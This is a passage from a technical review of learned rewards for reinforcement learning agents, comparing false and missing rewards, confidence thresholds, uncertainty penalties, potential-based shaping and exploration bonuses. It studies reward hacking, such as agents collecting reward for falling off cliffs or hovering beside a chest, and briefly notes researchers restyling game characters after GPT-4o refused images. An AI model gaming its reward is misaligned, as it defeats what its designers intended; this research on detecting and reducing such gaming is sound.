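Huang and colleagues then trained agents in three environments where rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game, the player crosses rooms full of hazards while collecting keys and treasure. In a Minigrid task, the agent walks through a grid of rooms and touches objects in a given order. In Crafter, the player gathers materials and makes tools.

These agents received the sparse task reward as well as the similarity scores, and followed a walkthrough written by experts, which had 97 instructions for *Montezuma's Revenge*. At each step, the program compared the agent's behaviour with the current instruction and added the similarity to the reward. When the total similarity for that instruction reached 2, the program moved on to the next instruction, whether or not the agent had carried out the current one.

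The researchers tested two scoring models, both based on CLIP and fine-tuned on expert play. Pixl2R scores only the latest picture, while ELLM- scores changes over a short stretch of play. For comparison, other agents received an exploration bonus called DEIR, which rewards new observations and uses no instructions. The score in the table combines the success rates on all subtasks, and it rises more when an agent starts to master a new subtask than when it improves at a familiar one. The scales differ between environments, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

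| Added to the task reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In every environment, agents with similarity scores did worse than agents with the exploration bonus. In Minigrid and Crafter, they also did worse than agents with only the task reward, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* they did about the same or slightly worse. Adding the exploration bonus to the similarity scores did not fix this. In Minigrid, agents with the bonus alone reached 55.5, but agents with both the bonus and Pixl2R's scores reached only 17.3.

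A map of where the agents earned their rewards helps explain these results. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the goal was to fetch a key and leave, but agents collected rewards over large parts of the first room, even for falling off a cliff. In Minigrid, the model also often failed to detect that an agent had reached its goal, perhaps because the game's plain coloured shapes look so different from the photographs CLIP was trained on.

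In Crafter, the walkthrough itself held agents back. It described a fixed route to mining a diamond but not what to do when a zombie attacked. Huang and colleagues report that no agent following these instructions did better than agents without them, whichever reward model it used. The drop from 16.8 to about 10 is therefore not due to wrong scores alone.

Crafter also shows that a model's accuracy on recorded play may reveal little about how well it trains agents. On test recordings, 98% of the behaviour that the two models classified as successful was successful. Agents trained with the same models still did badly, because they kept reaching situations unlike those in the recordings. However, the 98% may be too high, because it is inconsistent with the F1 score reported for ELLM-. The F1 score combines this figure with the share of successes detected. The paper gives it as 0.85, but the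 other published figures imply about 0.98.

### False rewards against missing rewards

Huang and colleagues suspected that false positives caused most of the damage. The trained models made both false positives and false negatives, so the researchers replaced them with programs that read the agent's true position from the game and made only one kind of error. One program rewarded the agent for reaching the places named in the instructions but left out a certain percentage of them. Another rewarded all of these places and also gave a small one-time reward of 0.1 at other locations, covering the same percentage of the map. Agents trained with the false rewards scored clearly lower.

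The comparison is slightly uneven because a map has far more locations than the instructions have targets, so false rewards at 10% of locations can greatly outnumber missing rewards at 10% of targets. The experiment shows that small false rewards scattered widely do more harm than a few missing rewards, but not that one false reward does more harm than one missing reward.

Another experiment, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, tested more realistic errors. Agents had to get through three rooms to an exit, and most also received random network distillation, the exploration bonus from the NetHack discussion. In the table, speed of learning is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so higher is better.

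| Added to the task reward | Speed of learning | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% |
| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect scores | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and perfect scores | 0.608 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and scores that also reward near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exploration bonus and scores that ignore the order of instructions | 0.051 | 16.7% |

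Agents rewarded for near misses more often visited dead ends, such as a cliff near a target where falling off could earn a small reward, although near-miss rewards could also help an agent find its way. Rewards that ignored the order of the instructions did much more harm. The last instruction was to walk left to the door, and agents kept trying to do this without first fetching the key that opens it. They could have earned more by carrying out every instruction, but they rarely got far enough to discover this, and they stayed stuck even with the exploration bonus.

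Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as an extreme case of missing rewards, because it is never rewarded for following instructions. It still learned much faster than the agents with false rewards. This comparison is fair for someone deciding whether to add an unreliable model to a system that already works. It is less useful for predicting how an agent with no other source of reward would cope with missing rewards.

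Even with perfect scores, agents without the exploration bonus learned more slowly than agents with only the bonus, though they all reached the exit. They followed the experts' route down a ladder and across a conveyor belt, while the agents with the bonus discovered that they could jump straight to a rope.

### Why overestimates may be worse

Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let V\*(s) be the discounted task reward that the best possible policy would collect from state s, and let h(s) be a forecast of it based on the learned score. If an agent is five steps from a goal worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, V\* is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A false positive makes the forecast too high. For example, if the model wrongly scores the agent as having picked up a key, h(s) may be 0.59 even though the agent has to go back for the key and is really fifteen steps from the goal,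 where V\* is about 0.21.

The argument builds on earlier work on learning with such forecasts, in which the agent receives the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-w)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$$

In this formula, r is the task reward, s′ is the next state, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The agent also uses a smaller discount factor, wγ, so it relies on the forecast instead of looking far ahead. When w = 1, the forecast has no effect and the agent trains on the original task.

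The resulting policy can fall short of the best one for two reasons: the learning algorithm may not have found the best policy for the altered reward, or the altered reward may itself point in the wrong direction. Only the latter, called the bias, depends on the quality of the forecast. It is at most

$$(1-w)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(w\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

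where π\* is the best policy for the original task, π is the agent's current policy, and Ṽ\* is the best achievable value under the altered reward. The first sum grows when the forecast is too low in states that the best policy would visit. The second grows when the forecast is too high in states that the agent itself visits. As the agent learns, it seeks out states with high forecasts, so its own behaviour can make the second sum larger and larger. The first sum has no such feedback, because the best policy's route does not depend on the agent's mistakes.

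If the forecast is "pessimistic", the second sum cannot be positive, which leaves only the first sum, and that appears harmless. Huang and colleagues conclude that false negatives keep the bias within its bound, but a single false positive can violate the condition.

This conclusion assumes, among other things, that each instruction corresponds to definite states of the game, which works for "fetch the key" but less well for "keep away from the zombie". The result also concerns only an upper limit on the loss, and a higher limit does not prove that the actual loss is greater.

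Pessimism here means that the forecast for a state must not exceed the immediate reward plus the discounted forecast for the best next state. This requires more than keeping every forecast at or below the true value. Suppose the true value of gripping a drawer handle is 0.8 and the model forecasts 0.5. When the drawer starts to move, the model fails to detect it and forecasts 0. Both forecasts are too low, yet the condition fails because no next state offers the agent a better forecast than the 0.5 it already has. A missed success at the wrong moment can therefore also mislead the agent.

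### Without a task reward

The argument applies only partly to an agent trained on a learned reward alone, because it assumes an agent that receives the task reward, which defines V\*, throughout training. If the model missed every success, the forecast would be zero everywhere, but that agent could still reach the goal by chance and learn from the task reward. An agent without a task reward would have nothing to learn from. The guarantee that the agent will end up solving the original task also requires raising w to 1 during training, which removes the learned score altogether, so it doesn't apply to an agent with no other reward.

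Overestimates are also dangerous when the agent has only the learned reward, and probably more so. An agent that also has a task reward may eventually discover that falling off a cliff brings no task reward, but an agent with only the learned reward never receives evidence that a high score for falling is wrong.

In an older experiment, *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) tested both kinds of error on agents that received only the faulty reward. They trained a simulated robot arm to move its hand to a given point, with a positive reward near the point and a negative reward elsewhere, and reversed some of the rewards at random. Agents still learned when a very large share of the positive rewards became negative, but their performance fell sharply when negative rewards became positive.

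The difference is striking because the errors were random, so no wrong position should have earned more reward than another. On average, reversing half of the negative rewards narrows the gap between success and failure exactly as much as reversing half of the positive ones. But a learning agent fails far more often than it succeeds, so errors in the rewards for failure add noise to almost every step.

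Lin and colleagues took the idea to an extreme with a reward that is positive only when the camera picture exactly matches a picture of the goal. This reward has no false positives but misses practically every success. It worked because of goal relabelling. After each attempt, the program treats the position the arm actually reached as the goal, so even a failed attempt provides an example of success. With some further adjustments, agents trained this way did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, including at pushing a rope into a given shape.

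Goal relabelling also limits what this experiment shows about missing rewards, because it provides successes that an agent would otherwise lack early in training. It works only when the program can replace one goal with another, such as a position or a picture. Agents trained without it depend more on the reward model detecting their first successes, so a reward model can also withhold rewards too often.

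### Paying once, and only when confident

Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information) to reduce false positives. The program collects scores for recordings known to match their instructions and sets a threshold that about 90% of them pass. During training, behaviour that scores below the threshold earns nothing, so the agent can no longer collect small rewards for behaviour that vaguely resembles the instruction. The first time the agent passes the threshold, it earns a single reward and the program moves on to the next instruction.

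The threshold controls the share of successes that the model misses, at about 10%. It places no limit on the share of failures that the model rewards, which depends on how similar the agent's failures look to successes. BiMI therefore also reduces the reward for instructions that seem to be fulfilled too often:

$$R(\tau,l)=\max\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{score}(\tau,l)\ge\hat q\}-p(l),\;0\big)$$

Here τ is the agent's recent behaviour, l is the instruction and q̂ is the threshold. The term in bold is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p(l) is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the score reached the threshold. If the model detects "climb the ladder" at 2% of steps, the reward is 0.98. If the model detects it at 60% of steps, most of these detections are probably wrong, and the reward is only 0.4.

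The table shows the results with BiMI, with and without the exploration bonus. DEIR on its own appears again for comparison.

| Added to the task reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |
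| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Without the exploration bonus, BiMI raised Pixl2R's result in Minigrid from 12.4 to 37.5, compared with 24.9 for agents with only the task reward. Most of the improvement came from the one-time reward, which raised the result to 31.2 without the reduction for frequent instructions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, BiMI helped only a little, perhaps because its rewards are themselves sparse.

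Huang and colleagues emphasise the combination with DEIR, an exploration bonus, and compare it with the original similarity scores. In that comparison, the Pixl2R version improved by 88% in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 364% in Minigrid. But much of this improvement comes from the exploration bonus, so DEIR alone is the better comparison. The combinations clearly beat it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, by 53% and 60%. In Minigrid, they beat it by 4% and 1%, less than the variation between runs. In Crafter, they scored 44% and 34% lower than DEIR alone, and also lower than agents with only the task reward.

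BiMI assumes that frequent detections are mistakes, which is wrong in Crafter. A player has to drink, eat and sleep repeatedly to survive, and BiMI reduced the reward for all three. Without this reduction, the one-time reward did slightly better than the original scores, but the walkthrough was still unsuitable.

*Montezuma's Revenge* provides the best evidence that adding a cautious learned reward to exploration can help. The rewards were now concentrated at important places, and agents earned very little for falling off cliffs. The exploration bonus kept them moving between these rare rewards. They also fetched the first key more often. But mastering the game takes about a billion steps, and none of the agents came close to finishing it in the 8 million allowed.

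### What a stricter threshold costs

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on thresholds, from a real robot arm that performs tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts. The researchers trained a video model to predict what the arm's camera would see after each action. The arm's policy could then practise in the generated videos, and a vision-language model picked out the successful attempts for the policy to imitate.

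When the researchers simply prompted this model for a yes-or-no judgement, it was too generous. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 attempts that people had labelled, 22 of them successful, the results were:

| Criterion | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accepted attempts that were successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 22 | 8 of 18 | 65% |
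| Probability above 0.8 | 10 of 22 | 2 of 18 | 83% |

The stricter criterion removed three quarters of the false positives but also a third of the recognised successes. This was worthwhile because it is easy to generate another attempt on video. After two rounds, the average success rate over five tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when the policy imitated only its successful attempts on the real robot. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy with the more generous criterion, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the stricter one.

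This policy had learned from demonstrations and already succeeded in almost half its attempts. If the error rates in the table held for a policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the stricter criterion would raise the share of rewards that were deserved from about 0.15% to 0.4%. A threshold that works well for a competent policy could be far too lenient for a random one, and making it strict enough might leave the random policy with no rewards.

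Luo and colleagues found a remedy that doesn't reduce successes, though it works only in simulation. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, re-renders the pictures, and has Robometer score them. If the arm opened the upper drawer, that drawer appears unmoved, and the attempt gets little reward. With this change, wrong-drawer failures rose no more than under the true reward, and the success rate improved as much. A simpler rule, withholding the reward whenever another object had moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers.

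### Keeping up with the agent

Some of the systems described earlier keep retraining the reward model on the agent's latest behaviour. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned theirs once, after the first round, on the policy's own attempts. This correction relied on people to label whether each attempt had succeeded when they reset the robot. Huang and colleagues did not update their models during training because they thought updating large models would take too much computation.

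Updating the model with its own labels takes less effort but can't correct a consistent mistake. If the model labels hidden drawers as open, it will do the same in the new pictures. Correcting this would require new labels from people or a more capable model.

Another approach is to rely less on the reward model's scores when they are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces each reward in proportion to two kinds of uncertainty, one that arises when behaviour is unlike the reward model's training data and another that arises when the people who labelled that data disagreed. The method needs no true rewards and works with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms.

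*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty instead:

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}=\hat r-\lambda\,\alpha$$

where r̂ is the model's score, α is its estimated uncertainty, and λ sets the degree of caution. With λ = 2, a score of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3 becomes 0.3, while a score of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.05 becomes 0.4. The familiar result now wins over the one that only seemed better. The method chooses the best of several answers from a language model, so it has not shown that the penalty would withstand an agent that keeps learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does use uncertainty during training, by giving unreliable scores less influence on each update. It reports less reward hacking on three collections of preference data, but again for language models.

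All of these methods would be harder to use with an agent that starts from random behaviour, because its first real success is also likely to be unfamiliar to the reward model. A penalty for uncertainty would reduce the reward for opening the drawer for the first time, just as it reduces the reward for hiding the drawer. An exploration bonus does the opposite and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so anyone combining the two has to decide which kind of novelty to encourage.

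## Why can an agent get stuck on sound scores, and what does an exploration bonus add?

An agent can get stuck even when all its scores are reasonable. Staying near the goal may bring more reward than reaching it, or the scores may stop rising well before the goal, so the agent gains nothing by going further. An exploration bonus rewards the agent for trying new things, which often leads it to the goal. But the bonus fades as the agent gains experience, while any incentive to stay near the goal remains.

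### A key, a door and a chest

The clearest examples come from the two small games in *SENSEI*. Both run in MiniHack, a toolkit for making short tasks out of NetHack. In KeyRoom, a standard MiniHack task, the character has to find a key in a 15-by-15-square room, unlock a smaller room and leave by the stairs. Sancaktar and colleagues designed the other game, KeyChest, which puts the key in one room and a chest in another and ends the episode when the character opens the chest. The agent sees only the 25 squares around the character, plus a signal that the character has picked something up.

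To make the reward, the researchers first let an agent explore each game for 500,000 steps with an exploration bonus and no task reward. GPT-4o then compared 100,000 pairs of recorded pictures per game, for about $200, and chose the more interesting and useful state in each pair. It sometimes rejected a picture as a content violation, perhaps because the character's horned helmet looked demonic, so the researchers changed every character into a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. They then trained a small network to reproduce GPT-4o's choices, as in *Motif*.

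The resulting scores make sense, since they jump when the character is about to pick up the key and rise further when it carries the key to the door or chest. Yet agents trained on these scores alone did poorly in both games, over ten runs each. They seldom found the door in KeyRoom. In KeyChest, they hovered beside the chest and opened it far less often than agents that also received an exploration bonus.

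The agent fails in the two games for different reasons. In KeyRoom, the score changes little while the character carries the key across the large room, and most of the room is out of sight, so the agent has almost nothing to guide it to the door. In KeyChest, the character is already beside the chest, and one of the agent's only five actions opens it. An agent acting at random there would soon open the chest by accident, so one that keeps hovering has learned not to open it.

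Sancaktar and colleagues ran each method three times on Robodesk, the simulated desk. Agents with only the learned reward mostly handled the buttons, the drawer and a flat block. They neglected the sliding cabinet, an upright block and a ball, which are further from where the arm starts. Once an agent had found something nearby that scored well, it had nothing to gain from reaching further.

### How much waiting pays

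Suppose the learned reward is 0.8 for every step the character spends beside the chest with the key, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering for ever is then worth

$$0.8\,(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots)=\frac{0.8}{1-0.99}=80$$

Opening the chest gives a reward only once, because it ends the episode. Even if the model gave the open chest a perfect score of 1, hovering would be worth 80 times as much. The limit of 800 steps per episode makes little difference, because an agent that reaches the chest with 500 steps left can still collect about 79.5 by hovering.

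Every score in this example is sound. Standing at the chest with the key is better than searching for the key, and opening the chest is better still. The mistake is rewarding the agent again at every step for progress it has made only once.

Making the agent more short-sighted would not help. A single reward of 1 is worth more than a reward of 0.8 at every step forever only if the discount factor is below 0.2. At 0.2, a reward of 1 five steps away is worth about 0.0003, so the agent would never set out for the chest.

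Letting the episode continue after success helps. If the agent could stand beside the open chest and collect 1 at every step, opening it would be worth 100. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses fixed-length episodes for a similar reason, since the robot is meant to reach the goal position and stay there. This only works if the success stays visible. In KeyRoom, the character leaves by the stairs, so there is nothing left to score.

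Another option is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step. In the chest example, the penalty has to exceed about 0.8 before opening the chest at once beats hovering forever. But an agent in a corner with a score of 0.2 would then lose about 0.6 per step, so it would benefit from ending the episode in any way it could, including by dying if the game allows it.

Dividing the reward by the number of visits reduces the pay for waiting without this side effect. The second step beside the chest pays 0.4, the third about 0.27, and so on. Over 100 steps without discounting, the total falls from 80 to

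$$0.8\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)\approx 4.1$$

That is still more than the 1 for opening the chest, but the agent can do both by waiting for a while and then opening the chest. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces the value of opening by 0.01, while the nth step of waiting gives a reward of 0.8/n, so waiting is worthwhile for about 80 steps. Dividing by the cube of the count, as *Motif* does, reduces this to four steps. Without any division, the agent should wait forever.

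Counting requires events that repeat exactly, such as NetHack's messages. Two pictures of the same chest can differ slightly, so a program that compared them pixel by pixel would treat almost every picture as new. Sancaktar and colleagues used an exploration bonus instead, partly because they had no captions to count.

### Paying for changes in the score

An agent that earns a reward only when its score rises gets nothing for standing still. The best-known method of this kind is potential-based shaping, which treats the score as a potential Φ and rewards each move from state s to state s′ with

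$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

It has a useful mathematical property, which also prevents it from serving as an agent's only reward. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. Later steps cancel in the same way, leaving only the first and last potentials.

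As Müller and Kudenko explain, the potential has to be zero in every state that ends an episode. Otherwise the sum would depend on where the agent finishes, and the shaping could change which policy is best. With a final potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). It is also −Φ(s₀) if the episode never ends, because γ^T shrinks to zero.

The agent can't influence the starting state, so every policy gets the same total. Adding such shaping to a task reward is harmless because it changes the value of every policy equally. Without a task reward, an agent that opens the chest does exactly as well as one that hovers beside it or never picks up the key. Moving towards the chest does bring positive rewards, but the last step cancels them, because opening the chest reduces the potential from 0.8 to zero.

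To learn from changes in the score alone, the agent needs a formula that does not cancel completely. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, uses the plain difference between the scores of successive states:

$$r_t=\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The formula has no discount factor, and the final state keeps its score. An agent that discounts these rewards in the usual way receives a total of

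$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)+\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)$$

With γ at 0.99, every state before the final one contributes 1% of its score, and the final state contributes its full score. The effect is the same as if the agent stayed in the final state forever. The agent therefore no longer loses future rewards when an episode ends in success.

The table compares the three formulas for an agent already standing at the chest, assuming the model would give the open chest a score of 1.

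| Reward | Hovering for ever | Opening the chest at once |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself, at every step | 80 | 1 |
| Potential-based shaping | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Plain difference in scores | 0 | 0.2 |

Müller and Kudenko object that this use of score differences departs from potential-based shaping and can therefore lead to worse policies. The objection matters when there is a task reward, because potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy for that reward stays the best. This guarantee doesn't apply to an agent trained on a learned reward alone.

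In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) prevent the cancellation in another way. They keep the discount factor γ in the shaping formula, but discount the rewards by a smaller factor, γρ, when adding them up, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The potential k steps ahead then has a weight of γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)^(k−1) in the total. With γ at 0.99 and ρ at 0.5, the next state's potential counts for about 0.50 and the one after that for about 0.25, so the agent benefits from making progress early. They still add the shaping reward to a task reward, and point out that their method no longer has the guarantee of ordinary shaping.

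### When the judge contradicts itself

Lin's main reason for using differences was that language models make mistakes. If a model compares the same two states several times and gives different answers, its scores for them should not push the agent either way. Let c be the share of answers that favour the first state, and Δ the difference between the two scores. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the answers best when

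$$\Delta=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

If four answers out of five favour the first state, the best difference is about 1.39. If three out of five do, it is 0.41, and if the answers split evenly, it is zero. Lin proves that the two scores converge as the answers approach an even split. An agent that receives the difference then gets no reward for moving between the two states, whereas an agent that receives the score still gets a reward in both, possibly a high one.

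A reward of zero is safer than a misleading one, but it does not show the agent where to go. Lin illustrates this with maps of the scores in a grid world with two locked doors. When the rankings were fully consistent, the scores rose smoothly from the first room to the last. When the rankings were split evenly in one area, the scores were flat there but still sloped elsewhere, and when they were split evenly everywhere, the whole map was flat. An agent could cross a small flat area by chance, but on a completely flat map it would have to search the whole environment without guidance.

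Lin tested the method with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and no task reward. The tests used three grid worlds, with zero, one and two locked doors, and three simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting. In the grid worlds, agents usually learned faster and reached higher returns with score differences than with scores. This was clearest with GPT-4, which ranked 98% to 100% of the pairs correctly, and Llama 3 70B, which ranked 89% to 93% correctly. In the two worlds with locked doors, these agents also matched or beat agents trained on the task reward.

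Lin's agents, unlike those in KeyRoom, needed no exploration bonus to get through the doors. One probable reason is that the scores kept rising all the way to the goal. Another is that Lin could sample states from anywhere in the simulator, so the language model could rank states behind a locked door before any agent had opened it. In *SENSEI*, GPT-4o evaluated only states that an exploring agent had reached. Lin acknowledges that sampling states freely is impossible in most real environments.

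Ranking each pair several times helped with weaker language models. When Lin had the model Mixtral rank each pair once, its accuracy was 60% to 76%, and no agent learned to pass a locked door. With five rankings per pair, agents trained on differences learned faster and scored higher in all four environments, including the one with a single locked door. In a test with artificial errors, ten rankings that were each right only 60% of the time were enough for almost optimal play in the world with two locked doors.

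The artificial errors were independent, so they tended to cancel out. But a language model that misunderstands the task makes the same mistake each time, so repeating the question only makes the wrong score more certain. In one of Lin's control tasks, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed, and the weaker models encouraged it to move ever faster. Agents trained on score differences did worse on this task than agents trained on the scores.

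Lin found that both scores and differences led to reward hacking without a penalty per step or a similar correction. But the size of the penalty mattered much less with differences, while many of the penalties tested stopped agents trained on the scores themselves from learning. The chest example suggests why. An agent that receives the score itself keeps hovering until the penalty is almost as large as the score. With differences, hovering already earns no reward, so even a penalty of 0.01 makes the agent lose reward by hovering.

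### Rewarding disagreement

None of these formulas would lead the agent in KeyRoom to the door if the scores stay flat along the way. For this, Sancaktar and colleagues add an exploration bonus, taken from a method called Plan2Explore. The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. It summarises the current situation as a list of J numbers, and eight further networks each try to predict the next list. The bonus is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the list:

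$$r^{\text{dis}}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathrm{Var}_n\big(\hat z_j^{\,n}\big)$$

where ẑⱼⁿ is network n's prediction of the jth number. For example, suppose one number will be 1 if the chest opens and 0 if it stays shut. Before anyone has tried the key, four networks might predict 1 and four might predict 0, giving a variance of 0.25. After the agent has opened the chest several times, all eight predict 1 and the variance falls to zero.

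When outcomes are random, disagreement between the networks is a better guide to exploration than prediction error. No network can predict a coin toss, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors could watch coin tosses forever. If the agent is rewarded for disagreement instead, the bonus disappears after enough tosses, because all eight networks predict the same average.

The world model also learns to predict the interest score itself, so the agent can plan towards interesting situations without a new query to GPT-4o. Sancaktar and colleagues then combine the two rewards by a rule that depends on the situation:

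$$r=\begin{cases}\alpha_{1}\,r^{\text{sem}}+\beta_{1}\,r^{\text{dis}} & \text{if } r^{\text{sem}}\ge Q\\[4pt] \alpha_{2}\,r^{\text{sem}}+\beta_{2}\,r^{\text{dis}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here r^sem is the learned reward, and Q is a threshold that moves with the agent's experience. The table shows the weights they used.

| Environment | Share of states above the threshold | Weights above it (learned reward, bonus) | Weights below it (learned reward, bonus) |
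|---|---|---|---|
| KeyRoom | 10% | 0.3 and 1 | 1 and 0.1 |
| KeyChest | 10% | 0.25 and 1 | 1 and 0.05 |
| Robodesk | 25% | 0.1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

In an ordinary situation, the agent mainly seeks something interesting, such as the key. Once it gets there, the bonus becomes the main influence on its behavior, and the agent tries actions with uncertain results. The idea comes from Go-Explore, an earlier method that first returns to a promising place and then explores from it.

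With this rule, agents picked up the key, opened the door and reached the chest more often than agents trained with Plan2Explore alone. They also completed both games more often, without receiving the task reward. On the desk, they handled most objects more often than agents trained with either of two exploration bonuses, Plan2Explore and random network distillation.

The desk experiment had some human help. The researchers specified in GPT-4's prompt what counted as interesting, such as holding an object or opening the drawer, though agents did about as well when GPT-4o wrote its own description of the scene from one picture. The researchers also wrote a program that used the simulator's internal variables to select pairs contrasting interesting with uninteresting behaviour. They believe a larger random sample would have made this selection unnecessary.

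### Why a fixed mixture is harder to tune

A simpler method is to add the two rewards with fixed weights, as Adeniji and colleagues do. Sancaktar and colleagues tried six pairs of weights on the desk, and none beat their switching rule or matched it consistently. When the learned reward had a large weight, the agents went back to the buttons, the drawer and the flat block, as if they had no bonus. All four settings of the switching rule did at least as well as Plan2Explore. With only three runs per setting, small differences between settings mean little, but the agents with a large weight on the learned reward clearly kept to a few nearby objects.

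Fixed weights are hard to choose because the bonus shrinks during training. Suppose an interesting state has a learned reward of 0.8, and the bonus there falls from 0.5 to 0.05. With equal weights, the bonus makes up 38% of the total at first and only 6% later. Under the switching rule for the desk, the learned reward in that state counts for 0.08, so a bonus of 0.05 still makes up 38%. A designer could instead give the bonus a much larger fixed weight, but the agent would then chase anything new early in training and ignore the learned reward.

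### How long the bonus lasts

The switching rule weakens the incentive to hover but does not remove it. In KeyChest, it cuts the learned reward in the most interesting states to a quarter, so a score of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.2 per step, and hovering forever is worth 20 instead of 80. Opening the chest still gives a reward only once, and a single bonus seems unlikely to make up the difference.

The agent's ignorance probably matters more. Until it has opened the chest, its world model has no evidence that opening ends the episode. The model may predict a long future beside an interesting object whether the agent opens the chest or waits, so a small bonus for the uncertain action is enough to make the agent open it. After several openings, the model can predict the end of the episode and the eight networks' predictions agree. The bonus then disappears, and waiting scores higher again.

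The openings remain in the agent's recorded experience, and the world model has learned from them. To test whether this helps with later tasks, Sancaktar and colleagues gave new agents the world models from the first 500,000 steps and switched on the task reward. These agents learned both games faster than agents with world models from Plan2Explore or agents that started from scratch. In KeyRoom, PPO without a world model took more than 20 million steps to solve the task consistently, 10 to 100 times as many as the new agents needed. Part of that gap comes from using a world model, which makes learning more efficient even without the learned reward.

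During exploration, the agent only has to produce the behaviour the experimenter wants often enough for the world model to learn it; it doesn't have to settle on that behaviour. For the final policy to open the chest reliably, the experimenter still needs a reward that is higher for opening than for waiting.

### Novelty of no use

Exploration bonuses have the opposite weakness to learned rewards, because they keep the agent moving but most of what it finds is useless. With Plan2Explore, for example, the arm stretched on the desk. Random network distillation kept the arm moving around the centre of the picture, where it mostly hit the buttons because they were close by. In the two MiniHack games, Plan2Explore's world models did not consistently make later learning faster than starting from nothing.

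These habits can also affect a learned reward, because the reward model learns from recorded behaviour. Sancaktar and colleagues tested this by having the hand-written program, instead of GPT-4, label two collections of recordings. One came from Plan2Explore, whose arm stretches often pushed the cabinet and the upright block, and agents trained on the resulting reward concentrated on those two objects. The other came from a method that used the objects' exact positions and had interacted with them in more complex ways. Agents trained on that reward paid more attention to the ball, the flat block and the drawer. They also handled objects more often overall, so better recordings could improve a learned reward even when the same program labelled them.

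Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *Exploring Beyond Curiosity Rewards*, address the same weakness, that most of the novelty a curious agent discovers has little to do with the task. Their system, iLLM, gives a language model a text description of what the agent has seen and done. The language model generates possible actions and compresses the agent's history, and the system uses the results to shape exploration. iLLM can also work without the text description by translating states and actions directly into the numerical form the language model uses for words. In text-based puzzles, MiniHack, Atari games and Crafter, iLLM needed less experience than earlier curiosity methods. These results support adding a language model's knowledge to curiosity, but they do not test whether that knowledge would be enough on its own.

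### Separating the two contributions

The most informative experiment compares agents trained with the learned reward alone, the bonus alone, and both together. *SENSEI* includes all three, and agents trained with both did best. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, set out to make a similar comparison in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square.

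At each step, the language model Llama 3.2 receives the goal and a list of the objects in view, and rates from 0 to 10 how much the new state helps. A second network learns to compress the states into a simpler form and provides a bonus for surprising ones. The agent receives the sum

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\beta_{1}\,r_{\text{novelty}}+\beta_{2}\,r_{\text{language model}}$$

where the task reward is zero until the agent reaches the green square, and is larger if it gets there quickly. Every agent in the experiment received the task reward, so none learned from the language model's ratings alone.

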